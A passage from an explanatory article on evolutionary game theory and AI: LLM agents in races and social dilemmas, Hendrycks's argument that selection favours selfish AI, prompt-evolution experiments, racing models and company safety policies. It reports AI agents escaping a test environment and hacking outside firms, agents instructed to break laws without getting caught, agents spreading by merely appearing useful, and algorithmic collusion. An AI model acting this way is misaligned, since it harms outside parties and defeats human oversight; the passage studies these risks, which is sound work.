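Races with more competitors did not show the steady decline in safety that the theory predicts. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83% and 87%. These results are a weak test of the theory because each model ran only ten races at each combination of risk and group size, and the round payoffs changed with the number of players.

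### Did the players understand the game?

Fernández Domingos and Han required people to pass a comprehension test before the race, and 27 failed. Pham and colleagues ran a similar audit on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not among the seven. They asked it 41 questions about the game in several wordings and got 685 answers.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
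| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

Qwen2.5-7B therefore got the rules right but couldn't keep track of the race. Its accuracy was 52% when it had to do the arithmetic itself and 76% when the prompt included the correct calculation.

Qwen2.5-7B's behaviour also varied with details that shouldn't matter. Pham and colleagues presented the same game through eight different stories and replaced the words SAFE and UNSAFE with the letters P and Q, varying which letter stood for which. The model never chose the unsafe option when the story was about technology, but it did so up to a third of the time in other stories. The story made a difference only when P stood for SAFE.

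The audit does not measure how well the seven stronger models understood the race. Claude Opus 5's choices changed sharply with the level of risk, which suggests that it at least took the risk into account. GPT-5-nano was about equally safe at every level, so its choices alone don't show whether it followed a considered policy or habitually picked the option labelled "safe".

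## What happens when AI agents are themselves the population?

AI agents, which are programs that run on language models, can now trade, negotiate and share resources for their users, so they can also form a population. Like a strategy, an agent can spread without intending to, because people or other programs copy whatever earned more. This copying can happen at several levels.

| What spreads | How it spreads | Where new variants come from |
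|---|---|---|
| a user's choice of model and instructions | users switch to what worked well for others | users try something else |
| a prompt, meaning an agent's standing instructions | someone copies the prompts of the agents that earn most | each copy contains changes |
| a model's design and training | developers build new versions on successful old ones and retire the rest | developers change the design, data or training |

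### Would competition favour selfish AI?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will probably make the most influential AI agents selfish. "Selfish" here means behaviour that helps an agent's own kind spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. The argument has five premises:

1. There will be many AI agents with different traits.
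2. New agents will resemble earlier ones.
3. Agents with certain traits will spread faster.
4. Competition will weaken people's control over which traits spread.
5. Selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and the mechanisms that protect cooperation in nature won't protect humans from AI.

Premises 1 to 3 are the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and they don't require genes. AI seems likely to meet them, since companies already adapt models to different tasks, build new versions on old ones and drop those that sell badly. Variation may be limited, though, if most agents run on a few models, and that would slow selection. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues had language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma that more than 1,200 people had played on networks in 2012. On the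 square lattice, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 17 percentage points among people, but only 7 among copies of the model that came closest to the human average.

Hendrycks supports the fourth premise with an example of two companies. One tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can also profit from breaking the law, so the first company loses business or relaxes its instructions. Companies that check their agents' work may likewise lose to companies that don't. As evidence that such pressure already exists, Hendrycks cites the move from hand-written rules, which people could inspect, to deep learning, which performs better but is much harder to understand. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that AI systems became more selfish.

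The fifth premise covers the mechanisms that sustain cooperation among animals and people. These mechanisms could lead AI agents to cooperate with one another but leave humans out. Reciprocity works only while both sides have something to offer, and humans may have little to offer agents that do everything better. Kinship would lead AI agents to favour one another, because they resemble each other far more than they resemble humans. Competition between groups would favour groups made up entirely of AI, unless including humans made a group more productive.

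In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. They use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. The more intelligent beings with foresight direct the process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild. They argue that domestication is a better comparison because people choose AI systems for traits such as obedience and non-aggression. Boudry's talk at the Foresight Institute, *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, gives the example of dogs, which people have bred to be friendly and obedient.

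The two sides agree on more than it seems. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and says it works in computers too. The two sides disagree about whether people will stay in charge of the selection. That depends partly on what people can observe. A dog breeder, for example, can select against biting only by noticing which dogs bite. Hendrycks points out that an agent can also spread by merely appearing useful.

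Selection also serves the people who choose the agents, and they are not the people the agents harm. An agent that breaks the law without getting caught may be perfectly obedient to its owner. The comparison with dogs is therefore more reassuring about the risk of agents turning against their owners than about that of their serving their owners at everyone else's expense.

The form of competition may also matter. In a simulation in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9–14% of agents' actions when the agents competed for survival under moderate pressure. When all of them survived and competed only to reproduce, the attacks stopped. But the paper attributes the agents' behaviour to what the language model learned in training, so this is evidence of how such models react to a situation, not of what selection produces.

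### Prompts that evolve in a market

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned again about evolving AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, and Boudry replied there that AI was "not yet" a Darwinian threat. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues consider this debate largely abstract and present an experiment instead in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026).

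Much of this research started from a 2024 experiment in which Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play a donor game, where agents can help others and earn a reputation for it. After each of ten generations, the more successful half of the agents survived and advised the newcomers that replaced the rest. Cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those on GPT-4o, and did not reliably rise among those on Gemini 1.5.

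Selection may not have caused these changes. A model that writes new strategies from old advice might make each one a little more cooperative than the last, whatever the old strategy earned. To separate this drift from selection, an experiment needs a comparison group in which payoffs don't affect which strategies are passed on.

Pilgrim and colleagues studied populations of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply and subtract five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid nothing for errors but 1 unit for each token, or piece of a word, that they wrote.

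When an agent went bankrupt, the simulation replaced it by picking one of the five most profitable agents and having Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". In the comparison group, which had no money, the simulation removed two random agents per round and replaced them with altered copies of other random agents. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
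|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| charge for text | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| no selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy rose considerably even without selection. The rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but it suggests that Claude's rewriting tended to produce prompts that asked for more careful work. The fine therefore does not account for the whole increase from 37% to 94%. Compared with the group without selection, the fine raised accuracy by 27 percentage points, and the charge for text lowered it by 57. Both differences were statistically significant.

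Accuracy collapsed to 10% even though the market didn't reward wrong answers in particular. Claude gets long calculations right more often when it writes out the steps, so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Across all agents, the correlation between text length and accuracy was 0.82. Prompts in this market came to include lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word".

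The pressure was strong. An agent that writes 309 tokens for a payment of 100 loses 209 per round and goes bankrupt in about five rounds. Even at the end, when the average was 160 tokens, the typical agent still lost money. In eight of the ten runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder.

The agents didn't know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they can't have been scheming. This supports Hendrycks's point that selection can produce harmful behaviour without intent. It also exposes a weakness in the comparison with domestication, since people who choose agents for one trait may change another without noticing. But the result depends on customers paying the same for wrong answers as for right ones, and Pilgrim and colleagues expect this to be a problem mainly where nobody can or does check the work. Selection here also produced useless calculators,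 which are very different from agents that seek power.

### Users who copy successful users

When agents interact in pairs, selection often favours cooperative ones. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested this with four newer models, using a method that Richard Willis and colleagues had applied to ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2025. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from three styles of prompt. Populations of 12 agents, four of each kind, then evolved by the Moran process until one kind took over.

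Cooperative agents won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style. Aggressive agents won between 2% and 27% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if payoffs had no effect. They won more often, 52–77% of the time, when they started with eight of the 12 places and one move in ten went wrong, but eight agents out of 12 would win 67% of the time without any selection.

Larger groups give a bleaker picture. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three games of 20 rounds each:

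- **Public goods:** The game doubles all contributions and shares them equally among the players.
- **Collective risk:** Contributing costs a player 1, and everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes.
- **Shared resource:** Each player harvests either a modest amount or twice as much from a stock that regrows unless the group takes too much.

Half of the prompts were for a *collective* strategy and used words such as "altruistic", and half were for a *selfish* one and used words such as "opportunistic". Each model first described a strategy in words and then turned the description into code. It wrote 512 strategies for each of these two attitudes in each game. During a game, the code received the number of other players who had cooperated, but not their identities.

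Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with a chosen model and attitude. Each generation, they played four games in random groups. Each user then looked at one other user at random and copied that user's model and attitude with a probability set by the Fermi rule with β = 1. Payoffs ran from 0 to 1, so even the largest possible gap gave only a 73% chance of copying. Users couldn't see one another's code, so anyone who switched received a new strategy of the chosen type. Model and attitude could also change at random, each with a probability of 0.25% per generation.

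The table shows the result after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is the players' total payoff, where 0% is the lowest total possible in the game and 100% the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
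| shared resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

In the collective-risk game, groups of 64 did about as badly as if everyone had always defected, with welfare of 23% compared with 24% if nobody ever contributed. Welfare is lowest when a group falls one contributor short, because 31 players then give up 1 each for nothing. In groups of four, constant defection would give 14%, so their 57% is a real improvement.

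### Why group size matters

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help through group selection. A group of four sometimes consists entirely of collective users, who then do so well that others copy them. But theories of group competition usually rely on groups that stay together, whereas the simulation keeps drawing new groups at random, so collective users don't meet each other more often than selfish users meet them. A further test counts against this explanation. When users played 16 games per generation instead of four, which evens out lucky and unlucky groups, the share of collective users stayed at 40% in the public goods game and fell only from 56% to 54% in the shared-resource game.

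A simpler reason is that people in small groups get back more of what they contribute. In the public goods game, a contribution of 1 returns 0.5 to the contributor in a group of four but 0.03 in a group of 64. Someone who overuses a shared resource likewise bears about a quarter of the damage in a group of four and almost none in a group of 64.

Small groups also make it easier to respond to what others do. Many of the strategies cooperate only if enough others cooperated in the last round. In a group of four, each player responds to only three others, so a single defection can end cooperation and a single contribution can restore it. In a group of 64, one player's choice rarely affects whether others cooperate, and withdrawing cooperation hurts contributors as much as defectors.

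This probably also explains why the results for GPT-5.4 Mini differ so much between the two studies. In Zúñiga Bolívar's pairs, it was the most cooperative of the four models. In Willis and colleagues' groups of 64, users who gave it selfish instructions made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the contrast comes from the different form of selection or from the scale. The results for groups of four suggest that scale matters a great deal.

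The findings for large groups hold when users respond more or less strongly to payoffs. With β = 4, welfare in groups of 64 was 1%, 24% and 8% in the three games, and with β = 0.25 it was 19%, 26% and 24%. Willis and colleagues stress that their results describe where copying leads, not how soon a real population would get there. Their model leaves out brand loyalty, the trouble of switching, and everything users want apart from payoffs. It also lacks most of what sustains cooperation among people, because the agents can't communicate or build reputations, and their code can adapt during a game only in ways written into it beforehand.

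Those additions may not work with AI agents as they do with people. Willis and colleagues mention a 2025 study by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues that added punishment to a public goods game. According to its title, models built for reasoning became free-riders.

Agents that make their own choices may also respond less to success than the simulated users do. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups shared out points over ten rounds. When one group was richer and switching was free, members of the poorer group did not leave on their own, although many agents running on weaker models accepted an invitation to switch. The group's norms had more influence. After a group turned on one of its own members, a signal of what the group considered right repaired the relationship, while an apology from the perpetrators did not. Such agents behave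 more like conformists than like people who copy whoever earns most, so a population of them could keep a good or bad norm for a long time.

### Comparing agents within one group or across many

Cooperation is harder in a larger *group* but can be easier in a larger *population*. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a collective-risk game for six agents. Each agent starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group collects less than 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. Splitting the target equally takes 20 units from each agent, so reaching it is worthwhile for the group only if p is above one half.

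Four of the five models tested contributed about 20 at every risk above zero, so their cooperation depended little on how large the risk was. By contrast, human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half of the games at a 90% risk and in none at 10%.

When different models share a group, a single agent can make the whole group fail. Qwen3-235B often contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. If it does this in a group with five agents that each contribute 20 in total, the group collects 118 and misses the target of 120. Everyone would have kept 20 if the Qwen agent had contributed 2 more. Instead, with a 90% risk of losing what they have left, it expects to keep 2.2, which is still more than the 2.0 each of the others expects.

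Huynh and colleagues calculated each model's long-run share of the population using the Fermi imitation rule and rare mutation. In a population of six, agents can compare themselves only with members of their own group, and imitation favours Qwen. At a 90% risk, a population selected by imitation reaches the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if someone picks a model at random. In a population of 30, agents from failed groups also compare themselves with agents from successful ones. Imitation then favours Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributes exactly 20, when the risk is 50% or 90%. This shift from Qwen to Gemini occurs with as few as seven or eight agents. At a 10% risk, Qwen has the largest share in both populations.

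These rankings can change when selection is weak or when one of the five models is missing. In Willis and colleagues' study, cooperation collapsed in groups of 64 even though users could also copy people from other groups. Competition between whole groups may sustain it better. According to Huynh and colleagues, Luis Celiktemel and others found in 2026 that evolving prompts collapsed into defection when individual agents competed but stayed prosocial when groups competed.

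### When a few AI providers guide everyone

Millions of agents may take instructions from the same few companies, and a company that advises both sides of an encounter has a reason to care about both. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) treats these *guidance providers* as the real players. Each provider tells its clients what to do and tries to maximise their total payoff. Clients always obey, but they don't know which provider advises the other side.

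The donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 shows how this changes the incentives. Suppose a provider advises a share p of the population and tells one more client to cooperate. The client loses 1 and the other player, who is also the provider's client with probability p, gains 3. The provider's clients together gain 3p − 1 on average, so cooperation is worthwhile for any provider with more than a third of the market, which is Hamilton's rule with market share in place of relatedness.

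If one provider has 90% of the market and the other has 10%, the large one therefore tells its clients to cooperate and the small one tells its clients to defect. The small provider's clients do better, averaging 2.7 against 1.7. Shaki and colleagues prove that this happens throughout their class of Prisoner's Dilemmas when one of two providers is large enough. In other games, a large share can be an advantage.

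The model holds market shares fixed. If users could switch to whichever provider's clients earned more, the small provider would grow. But once it passed a third of the market, it too would do better by telling its clients to cooperate, and the difference in payoffs would disappear.

Five equal providers each have only 20% of the market, so all of them recommend defection and everyone earns nothing. Repeating the game can change this. Shaki and colleagues prove a *folk theorem*, a result showing that patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes in a repeated game. Their theorem covers any combination of payoffs that the providers can jointly achieve and that gives each of them more than the worst the others could force on it. If providers care enough about the future, they have strategies that come as close as desired to those payoffs, and no provider can gain more than a tiny amount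 by deviating. In the example, full cooperation qualifies because it gives everyone 2, while the others can hold a provider's clients down to 0.

The difficult part of the proof is finding out who cheated. Providers can see that too many people defected, but not who advised them. The solution is to review one provider at a time:

1. The provider under review occasionally departs from the agreement on purpose, at random times that only it knows.
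2. If another provider cheats often, its cheating will sooner or later coincide with one of these tests. The total deviation is then larger than the reviewed provider could have caused alone, which clears it, and the review moves on.
3. If the reviewed provider itself cheats, deviations become more frequent than the tests can explain. The others then punish it for a fixed period.

The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that providers would reach it. Constant defection is also an equilibrium in the example, and the proof doesn't describe how providers would learn such an elaborate arrangement. Providers would also need to know each other's market shares, or at least the odds of different shares. The cooperation they sustain may benefit only their own clients. If those clients are sellers, the same reasoning shows how providers could keep prices high. Shaki and colleagues cite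 pricing algorithms that learned to collude without communicating.

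## How far do these models apply to real AI companies?

The race models describe about a hundred developers who race in pairs, see what others earn and copy whoever does better. In reality, only a few companies lead AI development, they plan ahead, and they may be competing in a race that happens only once. Some conclusions of the imitation models still hold despite these differences, because they also follow from models in which companies reason about their rivals.

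### Five objections

**There are too few companies.** The fixation formula works for any number of developers, so it is easy to check what changes. If Z developers race in pairs in a short race, imitation favours safety when

(1 − p_r)s < (Z − 2)/(3Z − 2)

With s = 1.5, the disaster probability has to exceed 78% for 100 developers and 85% for five. Safety does worse in the small industry because a safe developer can't race against itself, so it meets fewer safe rivals. But a small industry is also much less likely to get stuck with unsafe development. With p_r = 0.8, β = 0.1, a detection probability of 0.5 and the small round payoffs included, a lone safe developer converts an unsafe industry of five about once in 39 attempts, against once in 13 trillion for an industry of 100.

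**Companies plan instead of copying.** This matters less when only one outcome is stable. If a uniform population resists newcomers under imitation, its strategy is also a Nash equilibrium, so a planner with the same payoffs gains nothing by switching alone. Planning matters more when two outcomes are stable, because planners can agree to switch together, while imitators have to wait until enough of them switch by chance. Planners can also respond to a danger before it hurts anyone.

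**Companies can't see each other's payoffs.** Modellers can represent poor information with a low selection intensity, but the model then predicts little, as in the race experiment with people. The information may also be biased, because a company can see that a careless rival launched a product early but not how close that rival came to a disaster.

**A disaster may end the game.** Imitators learn about danger from other people's losses, but that doesn't help if no one survives the first loss. However, smaller accidents may come first and serve as warnings. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause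 is encouraging, but it doesn't show that rivals would also slow down.

**Nobody has measured the speed advantage or the disaster probability.** Even the companies find the danger hard to judge. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. One response is to trust the direction of the models' results more than their numbers. This is enough to apply the finding that more rivals make racing more tempting, but not to decide whether a real race is in the dilemma zone, which depends on the numbers.

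Evolutionary modellers accept that much of this work remains to be done. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* lists how firms, users and regulators influence one another as an open research question. To study this, it proposes more models, policy scenarios, experiments and simulations with language models, but it does not propose using data on how companies have behaved.

### Models in which companies think ahead

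*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) is the usual starting point. In its model, several teams differ in capability, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. If the AI is safe, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the losers get 1 − e, where e measures the teams' enmity. If it is unsafe, everyone gets 0.

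Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing just under s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. Letting the leader win gives the second team (1 − e)s. It therefore stays behind as long as

s ≤ Δ/e

A leader who is 0.2 ahead can maintain a safety level of only 20% if enmity is at its maximum of 1, but 50% if enmity is 0.4. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe. If the two best teams are equally capable, neither takes any safety precautions. As in the imitation models, a close race is dangerous, but in this model a large lead can make the leader safer.

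The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, can keep responding to each other's speed. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. Safety research advances at a fraction g of full speed. In the simplest version, the shared disaster occurs at a constant rate λ while the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety research.

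If both firms keep pace with safety research, their profits grow at g(α − β) without risk. If both race, profits grow at α − β, but with a risk of λ. Both firms therefore prefer the slower pace when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

Racing is still an equilibrium until λ exceeds a larger amount, (1 − g)α, which is the growth a firm loses by slowing down alone while its rival races. For example, let α be 1 per year, β 0.9 and g one half. If the disaster rate is below 5% a year, the firms race and prefer to do so. Between 5% and 50%, they can end up either racing or pacing, and above 50% racing is no longer an equilibrium.

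The middle range is like the stag hunt in the imitation model's compliance zone, but there is no Prisoner's Dilemma. If the firms start level with each other and with safety research, they can sustain a slower pace whenever both prefer it, because each can threaten to race if the other does.

That threat is weaker when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a fixed delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival doesn't know the model exists. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 20% a year, firms can sustain a slower pace only if the delay is at most eight months at a disaster rate of 10%, or 23 months at a disaster rate of 20%. With longer delays, a firm gains so much from a secret head start that the firms are back in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

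Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players decide when to deploy a powerful AI system. Suppose a safe system is worth 100 to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other player. Deployment costs 10, the system is safe with probability 50%, and a disaster costs each player 150. The expected payoffs are then:

- 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 − 10 = −35 for the player who deploys,
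- −0.5 × 150 = −75 for the other.

Both players would rather be first, even though being first means an expected loss. The disaster lowers both payoffs by 75, so it cancels out of the comparison, however bad it is. Tan calls the range of prizes for which players deploy at a loss the *suicide region*. Here it runs from 20 to 170, and it would extend to 320 if a disaster cost each player 300. Similarly, making disasters shared did not change the imitation model's thresholds in short races.

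However, this cancellation depends on comparing going first with going second. If neither player deploys, both get 0, which is better than −35. A player who was certain that the other would wait would therefore wait too, which makes the suicide region a stag hunt. Tan misses this by treating the rival's acceleration as given. Tan also argues that voluntary pauses will probably fail because they don't change the payoffs, but in a stag hunt an agreement can work just by changing what each side expects the other to do. Such an agreement would stop working once the prize exceeded 170, because deploying would then be better than waiting even if the rival waited.

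Beliefs about safety can strengthen the incentive to go first. If each player thinks its own system is 50% likely to be safe and its rival's only 40%, going first seems to prevent an expected loss of 15. That is more than the deployment cost of 10, so both would rather go first even if the prize were worthless.

Tan proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for twice the damage that a disaster does to each player. Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive 47% of it for the players to wait as long as is best for them jointly. Tan concedes that no company could put up enough money to cover a global catastrophe, so the liability is better suited to disasters that society would survive.

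Gan models three labs that compete for a prize and share a danger. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and labs that arrive earlier are more likely to win the prize. Safety research continues in the meantime, so arriving later usually means less danger. Each lab therefore has to judge how much one more month must reduce the danger to be worth the wait.

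All labs together would require 0.25% a month, the rate at which they discount later profits. A lab deciding alone requires about 8.3%. It counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which triples the 0.25% to 0.75%. The chance of taking the prize from its rivals adds another 7.5%. Labs therefore race even though they would all prefer to go slower, as in the imitation model's dilemma zone.

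Gan assumes that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, then chooses the importance of the prize to produce that result, so the calculation doesn't show that the prize drives real labs. The size of the problem also depends on how dangerous racing is assumed to be. If racing at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a common rule cuts this to 5.8%, or to 4.1% if every lab also devotes five times as much of its computing power to safety. If the initial chance is 25%, the rule cuts it to 3.8%.

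### Do companies copy each other's safety policies?

In September 2023, Anthropic published a *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic hoped the policy would start a "race to the top". It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies later introduced filters against bioweapons similar to its own. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks.

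This looks like copying, but the timing alone can't rule out that the companies were responding to the same risks and political pressure. In the models, players copy those who are more successful, but nobody could tell within a few months whether Anthropic's policy had made it more successful. Publishing a framework also costs much less than delaying a product, so the spread of frameworks is weak evidence that costly restraint would spread.

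The contents of a policy can also change after others have copied the idea. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the company's announcements record changes in both directions:

| Date | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | full tests after six months of improvements instead of three |
| March 2025 | new threshold for AI that helps state weapons programmes | no promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
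| May 2025 | – | security standard excludes more kinds of insiders |
| February 2026 | regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | no unilateral promise to pause |
| July 2026 | must disclose when it redacts a public risk report | complete reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all with regular clearance |

The change in February 2026 is the most relevant to the race models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that some measures the old policy presented as unilateral commitments are only industry-wide recommendations in the new one. But *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, points out that earlier versions had already reserved the right to drop key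 commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. A company that changes its policy because of what it expects rivals to do is planning ahead, so on this point the models in which companies look ahead fit better than those in which they imitate each other.

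Two companies, one of them OpenAI, have rules that take their rivals' behaviour into account. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows it to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. This resembles the conditionally safe strategy, except that OpenAI doesn't promise to fully match an unsafe rival's behaviour.

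Anthropic's version has three parts, all of which apply to its future models that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research, or to the measures it takes against serious risks:

- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead,** it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **If all relevant competitors have strong safety measures,** it will match or exceed them, and delay until it can.
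- **If a competitor finds a significantly better safeguard,** Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, provided that this takes no more effort or money than it took the competitor. It doesn't promise to delay.

Under the first clause, Anthropic would use its lead for safety, as the leader does in *Racing to the Precipice*. The second has the same weakness as a pledge among many developers, because a single careless competitor is enough to cancel it. The third is a promise to copy, but only where copying is not too burdensome. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases.

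### Would a pact to slow down hold?

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated slowdown or temporary pause in AI development (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). The following month, employees of leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives also signed it, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories write that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they are asking to prepare for coordination, not to slow down now.

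In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

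The models disagree about what would make such a pact hold:

| Model | What the pact needs |
|---|---|
| Imitation race with pledges | all rivals sign, and someone catches cheats early enough to make them lose the race |
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | an outside limit, or less enmity between teams, since each team chooses only once |
| Fudenberg and Koh | enough danger to make a slower pace worthwhile, and progress that rivals can see in time to respond |
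| Tan | a credible assurance that the other side will wait, and a prize too small to justify deploying alone |
| Gan | a limit on speed that binds every lab |

Much of the disagreement is about whether companies can respond to one another. In Gan's model, labs choose their research effort only once, so nobody can punish a lab for breaking a voluntary pledge, and the pledge fails. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a renewed race can sustain a pact without a government. Real companies can change course, but probably not immediately, so the delay before they notice a rival's progress matters a great deal.

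This makes transparency one of the most useful parts of the November plan. Evaluators inside the labs would shorten the time a company has to build a secret lead. Fudenberg and Koh also recommend this, and name METR, which tests AI models, as a possible evaluator. *Racing to the Precipice* found that teams can become less safe when they know more about each other's capabilities, but the teams in its model can't use that knowledge to enforce an agreement.

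Transparency without a limit on speed may achieve little. In late September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit speed, so Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. Audits could still lead labs to spend more on safety. In Gan's main example, if every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But the labs would also race faster, raising the share they devote to capability research from 50% to 75%.

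A limit that binds only some labs also reduces the risk only modestly. If one of Gan's three labs slows to the best common pace, the others slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. The wait in the November plan would apply to every lab the law covers, but it is short. Even the best common rule that delays the end of the race by no more than a year leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe in this example. Waits of two or three months would have to recur over several generations of models to add up to a year.

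The law would also have to apply in more than one country. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, where neither government can impose a limit on the other. Each side would then need tools to see the other's progress and respond to it, like those the July letter asks for.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it regulates. The models give this criticism some support. A common limit raises the labs' joint profits in Gan's model, and if every lab obeys it equally, the leading labs keep their lead. Gan also warns that competition law may block such an agreement, since rivals who meet to agree on a pace could also agree on prices or output.

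But a rule that protects established companies' profits by keeping out new competitors could also make the race safer. In Gan's main example, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The calculation leaves out what customers would lose from less competition and slower progress, so it can't show whether such a rule is worthwhile. A pact could avoid part of the problem by limiting only the most advanced developers. Anthropic's policy similarly recommends that regulators avoid burdening smaller developers unnecessarily.
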